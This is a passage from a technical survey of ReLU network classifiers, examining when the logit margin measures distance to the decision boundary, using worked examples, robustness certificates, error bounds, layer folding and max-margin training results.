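For the runner-up class, this is the logit margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient. As with a linear classifier, it is safer to take the smallest ratio over all j. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) give the formula in this form in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* and credit it to DeepFool, a 2016 attack.

Unlike the raw margin, the estimate is measured in input distance, so we can compare it between networks even if it is inaccurate. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 10, so their ratio stays the same. Adding the same function to every logit also leaves the estimate unchanged, because it changes neither the gaps between logits nor the gradients of those gaps.

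In a ReLU network, this is the candidate distance from the first section, which is exact if the nearest boundary point lies in the linear region of x. (With more than two classes, this holds for the ratio of the class that ties at that point.) Otherwise it can be too short or too long, as two networks with a single input x and f₂ = 0 show:

| At x = 2 | f₁ = x + 9·ReLU(x − 1) | f₁ = 10x − 9·ReLU(x − 1) |
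|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 11 | 11 |
| Slope at x | 10 | 1 |
| First-order distance estimate | 1.1 | 11 |
| Lipschitz bound, with L = 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Distance to the edge of the linear region | 1 | 1 |
| True boundary distance | 2 | 2 |

Both networks have their only boundary point at 0 and change slope at 1. In the left-hand network, the slope at x = 2 is 10, so the estimate puts the boundary at 0.9. But below 1 the margin falls only a tenth as fast, so the boundary is farther away than estimated. The right-hand network gets steeper toward the boundary, so the estimated distance is more than five times the true distance. The Lipschitz bound remains valid for both because it uses the steepest slope anywhere rather than the slope at x.

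### DeepFool and margin-based training

DeepFool corrects the estimate by repeating it. As Brau and colleagues describe the method, each step computes the estimate for every class and moves to the nearest linearised boundary. The method stops as soon as the predicted class changes, typically after about three steps. In the left-hand network above, the first step goes from 2 to 0.9 and the second from 0.9 to 0, so the total is the true distance, 2. In the right-hand network, the first step goes from 2 to −9, which changes the class, so the method stops and returns a distance of 11. DeepFool's result is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to that distance.

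Jakubovitz and Giryes use the estimate in training. They point out that the ordinary loss already enlarges the gaps in the numerator, so they add a penalty on the denominator. The penalty is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the summed squares of all the logits' derivatives. They justify it by showing that the estimate is at least the margin divided by √2 times this norm. The √2 appears for the same reason as before: the gradients of two logits can point in opposite directions. This result doesn't give a lower limit on the distance itself, because it only bounds the estimate.

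In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) apply the distance estimate from earlier work on large-margin training to finished networks. They compute it for the training images at the input and at several hidden layers, and use the results to predict how far test accuracy will fall short of training accuracy. The scaling problem returns at hidden layers, because multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes all the distances measured between the two layers without changing the network's outputs. They therefore divide each estimate by the overall spread of the representations at that layer.

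### Certificates from linear regions

The first-order estimate becomes a guarantee if one also checks where the linear region ends. In *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, Singla and Feizi (2019) compute the smallest first-order estimate over the other classes and the distance to the nearest face of the linear region. The smaller of the two is their "simplex certificate", a proven lower limit on the boundary distance. The limit holds because the nearest boundary point is either inside the region, where it is at least as far away as the estimate, or outside, where the path to it has to cross a face. For both networks in the table, the certificate is 1, half the true distance.

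A face is where a hidden unit switches on or off, and the distance to it is likewise the unit's input before the ReLU divided by the norm of that input's gradient. One forward pass gives all these distances. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the certificate took 0.0037 seconds per input, while three earlier methods took between 0.73 and 1.26 seconds. Singla and Feizi copied the earlier methods' times from the papers on those methods, so the hardware and code may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of about 200 or more.

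One nearby face is enough to make the certificate small, and this network has up to 3,072 faces. Once a face is nearer than the estimated boundary, a larger margin doesn't improve the guarantee. Singla and Feizi compared their certificates with the distances DeepFool found for handwritten digits. The two were close for some images, which puts the true distance within a narrow range, but not for others.

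They also tried a certificate that allows any on/off pattern of the hidden units and divides the smallest resulting gap by a product of layer norms. It works only for networks with one hidden layer, and its guarantees were smaller than the simplex certificate's on every image they compared.

### How accurate the estimate is in trained networks

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) tested the estimate in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*. They trained ReLU networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using ten numbers to describe each image. They picked 200 test points on which a network disagreed with an average of networks trained from different starting weights. From each point, they followed the gradient and recorded where the output crossed zero. For most points, the crossing was close to where the estimate placed it, even in a network with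 938 parameters, and the agreement improved at 13,623 parameters and again at 6.4 million. A plausible reason is that the output of a very wide ReLU network is smooth away from the training points, because its many small kinks average out.

This is encouraging but limited. Points on which two similar classifiers disagree are near the boundary, so a linear approximation only has to hold over a short distance. The inputs also have only ten dimensions, far fewer than a photograph has. Finally, the test checks where the boundary lies along the gradient, but the nearest boundary point may be in another direction.

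Brau and colleagues studied that last error. They measure t(x), the distance from x to the boundary along the gradient direction, and prove that close enough to the boundary, t(x) is at most ρ times the true distance, for any chosen ρ between √2 and 2. The proof requires that the gradient at x point roughly along the shortest route to the boundary and that the boundary be nearly flat at that scale. Both conditions hold in a band around the boundary. The band is wide if the gradient there is large and changes slowly, and it is unlimited for a linear classifier.

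The theorem assumes an infinitely differentiable function. Brau and colleagues argue that one can treat a real network as a digitised copy of such a function, but for ReLU networks the measurements are better evidence than the proof. They compared t(x) with the shortest distance that any of three attacks found, and looked for the band in which the ratio stayed below 1.461:

| Image classifier | Width of the band | Average boundary distance | Average t(x) | Average DeepFool distance |
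|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.58 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.52 |

Over all the images in the comparison, t(x) overestimated the distance to the boundary by 25% to 71% on average, and DeepFool overestimated it by 22% to 30%. The comparison already excluded the images farthest from the boundary, and only 11% to 16% of the images it included fell within the band. For more than 99% of the images in the band, dividing t(x) by 1.461 gave a valid lower bound on the distance.

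These figures are for a search along the gradient, not for the first-order estimate, which is the margin divided by the gradient norm. One variant of the search, Newton's method, finds the crossing by repeatedly following the slope, and its first step is exactly that estimate. It gave almost the same average distances as a careful search by bisection, but for clothing and small photographs the band shrank to 0.01 or less. Brau and colleagues think this is because Newton's method can miss the nearest crossing, much as the estimate does in the right-hand network of the earlier table.

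Some evidence suggests that ordinary networks resemble that one. In a digit classifier, Jakubovitz and Giryes found an average Jacobian norm of 0.14 at the original images and 0.19 after DeepFool had moved those images across the boundary. If the relevant logit gap also steepens toward the boundary, the distance estimated at the original image will tend to be too long. After adversarial training, the two norms were almost equal, at 0.141 and 0.143.

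### Two uses from 2026

*Neural Expansion* (2026) applies the estimate one direction at a time. It defines the generalization interval as how far one can go from an input in a given direction before the predicted class changes, and proves that this is at least

(m(x) − δ) / ‖J·d‖₁,

where J·d is the rate at which the logits change in direction d, and δ is an assumed limit on the error of the linear approximation. Everything depends on δ. In the right-hand network of the earlier table, the linear approximation is off by 9 by the time x reaches the boundary. With δ = 9 the bound is (11 − 9)/1 = 2, which is the true distance, and with δ = 0 it is 11, which is false. Knowing δ requires knowing how the network behaves between x and the boundary, which is the original problem.

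The paper reports that the linear approximation holds surprisingly well. In a trained digit classifier, it stayed accurate up to a distance of about 1.2 in the directions to which the network is least sensitive, but only 0.4 in the most sensitive ones. The nearest boundary usually lies in a sensitive direction, so the approximation is worst in the directions that matter most for the estimate. The test considered only the direction of the last hidden representation, not its length, so it does not measure the error in the margin.

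*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) uses the estimate to check how storing a classifier's weights with fewer bits affects it. The method divides the change in the gap between the top two classes by the gradient norm, which approximates how far the boundary has moved, and compares this with the estimated distance to the boundary. In a small digit classifier that used the smooth tanh activation instead of ReLU, 8-bit weights left every predicted test label unchanged. Yet on a two-dimensional slice of input space, 43% of the grid cells that contained a boundary before or after the change contained one at only one of those times. On CIFAR-10, 6-bit weights reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but changed 5.3% of its decisions overall and 24.5% of those with small margins.

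For a single input, the gradient norm cancels out of Kiselev's comparison, leaving the change in the gap divided by the gap. Here the margin is enough by itself, because the disturbance is in the logits and doesn't have to be converted into input distance. If no logit changes by more than η, a margin above 2η keeps the decision the same.

With one constant L for the whole network, ranking inputs by guaranteed distance gives the same order as ranking them by margin, but their actual distances may not follow that order. In the previous section's network with f₁ = 4·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 and f₂ = 0, for example, the inputs (2.5, −1) and (−1, 10) both have a margin of 9 but lie 2.25 and 9 from the boundary. Dividing each margin by the gradient norm at the input, 4 and 1, gives both distances exactly. The results on ReLU networks therefore support judging distance from the margin together with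 its gradient, but not from the margin alone. The gradient at the input gives an estimate, while a guarantee requires the gradient over a neighbourhood.

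## Why a small margin need not mean a near boundary, and why rankings can reverse

The Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can grow, so an input with a large margin must be at least a certain distance from the boundary. People also treat a small margin as a sign that the boundary is near. Akhavan Attar and colleagues, for example, write that hard inputs near the boundary have smaller or "entangled" logits. To conclude from a small margin that the boundary is near, one needs the margin to grow at some minimum rate as an input moves away from the boundary. ReLU networks do satisfy such a condition, but in general only where the margin is below some threshold, and the constant involved can be huge.

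### A minimum rate of growth

Take two classes and let g = f₁ − f₂, so that the logit margin is |g(x)| and the classes tie where g is zero. If g is zero anywhere, there are positive constants c and ε such that

distance from x to the zero set of g ≤ c·|g(x)| whenever |g(x)| ≤ ε.

Mathematicians call an inequality of this form an error bound. The inequality also holds for more than two classes, because the logit margin is continuous and piecewise affine.

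The result comes from Hoffman (1952), *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, which bounds how far a point that almost satisfies a system of linear inequalities can be from a true solution. If the system Ax ≤ b has a solution, there is a constant c such that, for every x, the distance from x to the nearest solution is at most c times the amount by which x violates the inequalities.

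Applying Hoffman's theorem to each linear region gives the error bound. Each region is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, and g is affine on it, so adding g ≤ 0 and −g ≤ 0 gives a linear system whose solutions are the points in the region where the classes tie. A point x in the region violates at most one of the added inequalities, by |g(x)|, so there is a tie within distance c·|g(x)| of x. If the region contains no tie, Hoffman's theorem does not apply, but |g| has a positive minimum there. Since there are finitely many regions, we can take the largest c from the regions with ties and an ε below all the minima.

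Robinson (1981), in *Some continuity properties of polyhedral multifunctions*, proved properties of this kind for a broader class, set-valued maps whose graph is a union of finitely many polyhedral pieces. Dolgopolik (2022), in *Nonlocal error bounds for piecewise affine functions*, states the consequence for piecewise affine functions and shows how to estimate ε. One writes |g| as the minimum of several convex functions and finds the lowest value of each. The error bound holds wherever |g| is below the smallest positive value among these, or for every input if none is positive.

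Dolgopolik also shows when a single c works for all inputs. It always does for a network without biases. With biases, it does exactly when the zero set extends to infinity in every direction in which the bias-free network has zero margin. The tent network fails this condition, since its margin stays at 0.5 arbitrarily far out but its boundary is only two points. A single c can still work if a flat region runs alongside the boundary. One of Dolgopolik's examples equals 1 on the infinite strip between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, yet the distance from any input to the zero set is at most twice the network's value at that input.

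Dolgopolik proved that a piecewise affine function has an error bound on any bounded set. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so some c always works for images, although the nearest tie may still lie outside the range of valid images. The proof does not limit the size of c, and a single image with a tiny margin far from the boundary is enough to make c large.

### How large the constant can be

Hoffman called his own estimates of c unsatisfactory because, except in special cases, each takes an "inordinate amount of computation". *An easily computable upper bound on the Hoffman constant* (Peña, 2023) notes that a constant valid for every b is NP-hard even to approximate, and that the constant for a single b is similarly difficult. Peña's method is fast but covers only systems with b = 0.

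It is tempting to skip the computation and use one divided by the slope of the margin. A network adapted from one of Peña's examples shows why this fails. Let

f₁(x) = |x₁| + 0.01·x₂ − 1 and f₂(x) = 0,

where |x₁| is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) and x₂ is ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). At (0.1, 200) the margin is 1.1. The gradient there is (1, 0.01), with a length of almost exactly 1, so the first-order distance estimate is 1.1. But the nearest boundary point is (0, 100), at a distance of 100.

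The margin is shaped like a valley with steep sides and a nearly level floor. Following the gradient downhill from (0.1, 200) leads to the floor at x₁ = 0, where the margin is still 1, and continuing in the same direction leads up the other side. The margin reaches zero only along the floor, where it falls by 0.01 per unit. Here c has to be 100, even though the slope is at least 1 wherever it exists.

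A smooth function can't behave like this. If its gradient norm never drops below μ, following the negative gradient lowers the function by at least μ per unit of distance until it reaches zero. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* uses a condition of this type to show that if the gradient norm is at least μ near a piece of the boundary, changing the logit gap by at most η moves that piece by a distance of order η/μ. The result assumes continuous derivatives, and the valley shows that ReLU networks need a stronger condition. Subtracting 1 from f₁ moves the tip of the boundary from (0, 100) to (0, 200), a distance of a hundred times η/μ.

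### Dips that stop short of the boundary

The threshold ε can be a tighter restriction than c. Consider a network with one input and five hidden units, which compute

z(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2) − 2·ReLU(x − 3).

The graph of z is a zigzag that rises to 1 at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2, rises to 1 at x = 3, and falls from there on. Let f₁ = z + b and f₂ = 0. The table shows what happens at two inputs as the bias b changes. Distance means distance to the nearest change of class.

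| b | Margin at x = 2 | Distance at x = 2 | Margin at x = 1.5 | Distance at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With b = 0.1, the network predicts class 1 from −0.1 to 4.1. The point x = 2 is the centre of this interval, so it is 2.1 from the boundary, the farthest a class 1 input can be. Yet its margin is 0.1, the same as at x = 0, which is 0.1 from the boundary. For margins below 0.1 the error bound holds with c = 1, but c must be at least 21 to cover every input. With b = 0.01, it must be at least 201.

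With b = 0, the two logits tie at x = 2, but the network predicts class 1 on both sides of that point. This illustrates the other limitation of the error bound, which gives the distance to the nearest tie even if the predicted class doesn't change there. At x = 1.5, the nearest tie is 0.5 away, but the nearest class change is 1.5 away.

Exact ties of this kind are rare because they require a local minimum or maximum of g to be zero. A piecewise affine function has only finitely many local minimum and maximum values, so almost any small change to the last layer's biases removes the ties. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (2020) proves a related result for the hidden units: for almost every choice of weights and biases, the surfaces where units switch on or off cross those of earlier layers transversally. Even without a tie, though, the margin can be small far from the boundary.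 With b = 0.01, the margin at x = 2 is only 0.01, but the boundary is 2.01 away.

The last row shows the effect of lowering b from 0.01 to −0.01, which pushes the dip below zero and creates a narrow region of class 2 around x = 2. At x = 1.5 the margin falls only from 0.51 to 0.49, but the distance falls from 1.51 to 0.49. Because the boundary distance, unlike the margin at a given input, is not a continuous function of the weights, a slight change to a network can bring the boundary much closer to an input while barely changing the logits there.

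### When the order of margins fixes the order of distances

Suppose that a network has no dips, and that the Lipschitz bound and the error bound both hold everywhere. The distance then lies between m(x)/L and c·m(x), but the order of two margins can still be the reverse of the order of the distances. The network

f₁(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) and f₂(x) = 0

has its only boundary point at zero. At x = 1 the margin is 10 and the distance is 1. At x = −4 the margin is 4 and the distance is 4.

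Let A and B be two inputs, with A having the larger margin. The distance at A is at least m(A)/L, and the distance at B is at most c·m(B). So A is certainly farther from the boundary if

m(A) > L·c·m(B).

In the example, L is 10 and c is 1, so the margins must differ by a factor of more than 10 to guarantee the correct order. No smaller factor is enough. At x = 1 and x = −1.01, the margins are 10 and 1.01, a ratio of 9.9, and the order is still wrong. The required factor is about 100 for the valley network and 21 for the zigzag with b = 0.1. The threshold ε matters only for B, since the Lipschitz bound applies to any input. In the zigzag, the order is correct whenever the smaller margin is below 0.1, regardless of the larger one.

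These figures use the best possible constants. In practice, L is a loose upper bound, which makes the factor larger. If guaranteed distances fall short by a factor of about 80, as in the ordinary classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, margins of 10 and 0.2 don't show which input is farther from the boundary, because they differ by a factor of only 50.

Using a separate slope for each class doesn't restore the correct order in general. It would in the example because the two inputs are in different classes. But in the earlier network with f₁ = 4·ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1 and f₂ = 0, the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 10) are both in class 1. Their margins are 11 and 9, but their distances to the boundary are 2.75 and 9.

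With three classes, even a linear classifier can place a point with a larger margin closer to the decision boundary. Distance is the margin divided by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and this norm can differ between pairs of classes. Let f₁ = 0, f₂ = −10x₁ and f₃ = −x₂. At (1, 100), the runner-up is class 2, the margin is 10 and the distance is 1. At (100, 4), the runner-up is class 3, and the margin and distance are both 4.

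If the margin ranks even one pair of inputs in the wrong order, then for some distance no margin cut-off can flag exactly the inputs within that distance of the boundary. For example, in the network 10·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), a cut-off meant to flag inputs within 2 of the boundary must flag x = 1, but it then also flags x = −4, which is 4 away. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a margin cut-off can separate fragile inputs from the rest at every chosen distance if and only if the network is margin-consistent. They also point out that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure margin consistency. In adversarially trained networks, the rank correlations they measured between margin and distance were mostly 0.7 to 0.85, which suggests that most pairs are in the right order.

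### Folding

The zigzag has a single interior dip, but deeper networks can have many more. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) attributes this to a hidden layer's ability to fold its input space, sending several separate parts of it to the same output. The function z is a version of the paper's construction. It folds the intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 on top of one another, so whatever a later layer that receives only z computes on one interval appears on all four.

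Multiplying z(x) by 4 and feeding it into a second copy of z gives z(4z(x)), which has 16 straight pieces. This takes two hidden layers of five units each, while the same ten units in a single hidden layer give at most 11 pieces on a line. A third copy would give 64 pieces with 15 units. The growth is similar with more inputs. For two inputs and three hidden layers of eight units, the construction by Montúfar and colleagues has 9,472 linear regions, compared with at most 301 for the same 24 units in one layer.

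Adding a bias of 0.1 to z(4z(x)) gives a classifier that predicts class 1 from −0.025 to 4.025. Between 0 and 4 its margin falls to 0.1 seven times without reaching zero. The margin is 0.1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, but the boundary is 0.025 away from x = 0 and 2.025 away from x = 2, which is 81 times as far. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm doesn't distinguish the two points, because the slope has magnitude 4 on every piece.

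The margin is misleading when the output turns back at a fold before reaching zero. Folding alone does not cause this. If the bias is −0.5 instead of 0.1, all 16 pieces cross zero, so each contains a boundary point, and the margin is exactly four times the distance at every input.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the layers before the last preserve distances locally, up to a constant scale, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point in input space would then correspond to the nearest one in feature space, and the two distances would be proportional. But distances have to be preserved along the whole route to the boundary, not just near the input. Suppose the zigzag network has a second hidden layer consisting of the single unit ReLU(z + 1), and f₁ is that unit minus 0.9. For inputs between −1 and 5, this is the same classifier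 as before, with b = 0.1. The last hidden representation now moves by exactly one unit per unit of input, except at the folds. Yet at x = 1.5 the distance to the boundary is 0.6 in feature space and 1.6 in input space, because a fold at x = 1 lies between the input and the boundary.

How much trained networks fold is less clear. Montúfar and colleagues looked for folding in a trained network by taking two images that produced similar values in a hidden unit and adjusting one until the values matched. Matching values are weak evidence of folding, since even a linear unit gives the same value for many different inputs. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures folding along straight lines between images of handwritten digits. Moving along such a line always increases the distance from the starting image, but it can decrease the number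 of hidden units whose on/off state differs from the start. The paper counts these decreases as folding. In larger networks, many more of the lines between different digits showed folding, but the amount of folding hardly changed.

However, their measure gives no direct information about the margin. They proved that it can detect folding only in networks with at least two hidden layers. The original zigzag has one hidden layer, and each of its units switches only once along the line, so the measure would classify it as unfolded despite its dip.

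Extreme folding also appears to be unusual. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that the weights producing the most regions typically occupy a small part of the space of possible weights. Earlier work found that, for random weights under reasonable conditions, the expected number of regions is at most the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For the 24 units and two inputs above, that bound is 576, instead of 9,472. Late in training, the number of regions near the training images can also drop sharply while robustness to adversarial attacks rises.

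Having fewer regions does not necessarily make the margin a better guide to distance. Patel and Montúfar also cite findings that networks that go through this drop tend to become nearly constant over large areas. Such networks have fewer folds but more plateaus like those of the tent network.

### Conditions for the margin to measure distance

The margin would be exactly proportional to boundary distance if, on the straight line from every input to its nearest boundary point, it fell at one constant rate. This requires all of the following conditions:

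- The score is the logit margin. The maximum logit fails because adding the same function of the input to every logit can put it in any order.
- Every tie is a change of class. The zigzag with b = 0 fails at x = 2.
- The margin falls all the way to the boundary, without dips or flat stretches. The zigzag with b = 0.1 and the tent network fail.
- The rate is the same for all inputs, in every direction and for every pair of classes. The network 10·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the valley and the three-class linear classifier fail.
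- The rate stays the same along the way. The previous section's network with f₁ = x + 9·ReLU(x − 1) and f₂ = 0 fails, because its margin is 1 at a distance of 1 but 11 at a distance of 2.

Ranking inputs correctly by distance requires a slightly weaker condition. The rate may change with distance from the boundary, as it does for positive inputs to that last network, but it must change in the same way for every input.

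## How training and architecture set the ratio of margin to distance

The structure of a ReLU network does not make its margin fall at the same rate for every input. If a trained network's margin does rank inputs by distance, the cause must be the loss, the training data or the design. Training with cross-entropy, the usual loss, moves the margin towards a value that expresses a probability. This value is proportional to distance only for certain data.

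### The ideal logit is a log odds

Suppose that inputs like x belong to class 1 with probability η and to class 2 otherwise. If a network gives class 1 the probability p, its average cross-entropy loss at x is

−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = η. With two classes, p = 1 / (1 + exp(f₂ − f₁)), so the ideal difference between the logits is

f₁(x) − f₂(x) = log( η / (1 − η) ),

the log odds of class 1. The logit margin is its absolute value.

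Labelling errors can make the ideal margin a poor measure of distance to the boundary. If a random 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, the probability η that an input is labelled positive always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The ideal margin, log(η/(1 − η)), then never exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.2 in magnitude, even for an input a thousand units from the boundary.

For some data, though, the two are exactly proportional. Let the classes be equally common, and let their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same variance σ² in every direction. The log odds are

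(‖x + μ‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / (2σ²) = 2μ·x / σ² = (2‖μ‖/σ²) · r(x),

where r(x) = μ·x/‖μ‖ is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on the side of class 1 and negative on the other. The ratio of margin to distance depends on the data. If ‖μ‖ = 1, it is 2 for σ = 1 and 8 for σ = 0.5, so a margin of 8 means a distance of 4 in one problem and 1 in the other.

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove this and extend it to several classes whose means are all equally far apart. The ratio is then the distance between two means divided by σ². If the means are not equally far apart, each pair of classes has its own ratio, and ranking inputs by margin can put them in the wrong order, as it did for the three-class linear classifier in the previous section.

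Panahi and colleagues also trained a small network with tanh activations on 20,000 points from two such Gaussians in the plane, for which the ratio is 2. Its test accuracy was 83.67%, compared with 83.69% for the best possible classifier. In theory, the probability at the boundary should change by a quarter of the ratio, or 0.5, per unit of distance. The network's probability changed by 0.507, so it learned nearly the right ratio, at least close to the boundary. However, the problem was easy because it had two inputs, heavily overlapping classes and plenty of data.

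If the two classes have different variances, even the ideal classifier can rank inputs wrongly. Take a single input, means of 1 and −1, and variances of 1 and 4. The log odds of class 1 are

(−3x² + 10x + 2.55) / 8,

and the boundary consists of the points −0.24 and 3.57. At x = 1, the mean of the narrow class, the margin is 1.19 and the distance is 1.24. At x = −1, the mean of the wide class, the margin is larger, 1.31, but the distance is only 0.76. More data or longer training would not correct this order, because these are the margins that minimise the loss.

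### Squared error gives a different logit for the same boundary

Some people train classifiers with squared error instead, using one output and the targets +1 and −1. The ideal output is then the average target, 2η − 1. For the two equal Gaussians, Panahi and colleagues show that this average is tanh(‖μ‖r(x)/σ²), which levels off at 1 and −1. The table compares the two losses for ‖μ‖ = σ = 1.

| Boundary distance | Ideal logit, cross-entropy | Ideal output, squared error | First-order distance estimate, squared error |
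|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.762 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.964 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.995 | 100.9 |

Both classifiers have the same boundary and, in theory, rank inputs in the same order. But between distances of 2 and 3 the squared-error output rises by only 0.03, so a small fitting error can reverse the order. Dividing the output by its gradient gives a worse estimate of distance, because the gradient shrinks faster than the distance grows. With cross-entropy, this first-order estimate is exact for these data.

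### After the network fits every label

With unlimited data, the ideal logits are the log odds. But a large network can usually fit every label in a finite training set. Once it has, doubling all the logits always lowers the loss, so no finite logits are best and the margins depend on how long training continues.

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a case small enough to follow exactly. Their network is

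f₁(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂) and f₂(x) = 0,

and it has two training inputs, x = 1 in class 1 and x = −1 in class 2. The best boundary is at 0, one unit from both. Once the network classifies both inputs correctly, with a low enough loss, gradient descent does move the boundary towards 0. But for almost every starting point the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

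Their update rules make it easy to compare margin and distance during training. Start with w₁ = 2.5, w₂ = −0.5, no biases and a step size of 0.05:

| | After 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin at x = 1 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Logit margin at x = −1 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Position of the boundary | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Boundary distance of x = 1 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Boundary distance of x = −1 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

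Between the two columns, the margin at x = 1 grows by 73% and the distance by 5%. The two inputs also have equal margins at different distances. Gradient descent would need more than 10⁴⁰ steps to bring the boundary within 0.01 of zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 random starts, of which 2,368 reached a low loss. They calculate that about 10% of successful runs have an imbalance at least as large as the one at this starting point.

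For larger networks, a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky extended in 2020 describes where training leads. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights and biases by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. Two-layer ReLU networks have this property. The theorem also replaces gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps. Write N(x) for f₁(x) − f₂(x), yᵢ for the label of training input xᵢ (+1 or −1), and θ for the list of all weights and biases. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training input is classified correctly, θ grows without limit, but its direction converges. After rescaling, the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

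minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They require θ to be a sum of the terms λᵢyᵢ∇N(xᵢ), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. No λᵢ can be negative, and λᵢ must be zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) is exactly 1, so only the training inputs with the smallest margin contribute to the sum. A network can satisfy the conditions without being the best solution. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the conditions to determine whether an example was in a network's training set. It also states a version for several classes and shows that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, leads to the same equations.

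In a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. An input with a margin of 1 is at distance 1/‖w‖, so the smallest weights give the largest distance. In a network with a hidden layer, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the parameters, not the steepness of the function they compute.

### Maximum margin, small distance

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a simple pair of networks to show how margin and distance come apart. With 10,000 input dimensions, let the i-th training input have the value 100 in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else, and put half of the inputs in each class. Both networks have one hidden unit per training input:

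- network A: N(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(xⱼ/50 − 1)
- network B: N(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ ReLU(xⱼ/100)

Here xⱼ is the j-th coordinate of x. Both networks have a margin of exactly 1 at every training input. In network A, one unit is on at each training input, and no other unit switches on until its coordinate reaches 50, so no change shorter than 50 alters the class. In network B, all the other units are just about to switch on. Raising the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class by 0.02 each, a change of length only 1.41, brings the output to zero.

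Network B is still a much better solution to the max-margin problem. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. When these numbers are chosen to minimize ‖θ‖², it is about 20,000 for network A and 200 for network B. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biases of −1 that keep network A's units off.

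The general theorem is about m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions. It assumes that they are nearly orthogonal: if p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)). Each class must also make up at least a fraction c of the inputs. Vardi and colleagues prove that for every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, there is one vector z that changes the class of every training input. Subtracting z from an input in class 1 lowers the output from 1 to −1 or less, and adding it to an input in class 2 raises the output from −1 to 1 or more. The length of z is at most a constant times

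√(d / (c²m)).

Under the same assumptions, there is a two-layer network with at least m hidden units that classifies every training input correctly and misclassifies one only if that input is moved a distance proportional to √d. If p is bounded and m is proportional to d, the length of z stays bounded as √d grows. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, the theorem allows about √d/log d training inputs, and the length of z is then about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

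The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training inputs. The vector z is a small multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the class 1 inputs minus the sum of the class 2 inputs. For a training input in class 1, the argument goes as follows:

1. The output at the input is exactly 1. If some training input had a larger margin, its λ would be zero, and the remaining conditions would then contradict one another.
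2. Subtracting z does not raise the input to any unit with a positive outgoing weight, because each such unit's weight vector points partly along z. The positive part of the output therefore cannot grow.
3. Subtracting z raises the input to the units with negative outgoing weights. Some of them may be off at first, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero they can be. Part of z is enough to bring them all to zero, and the rest lowers the output by at least 2.

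The size of z follows from near-orthogonality. A sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d has length about √(md). Scaling this sum by a factor of order 1/m is enough, so z has length of order √(d/m). The same change affects all the units, though each contributes little.

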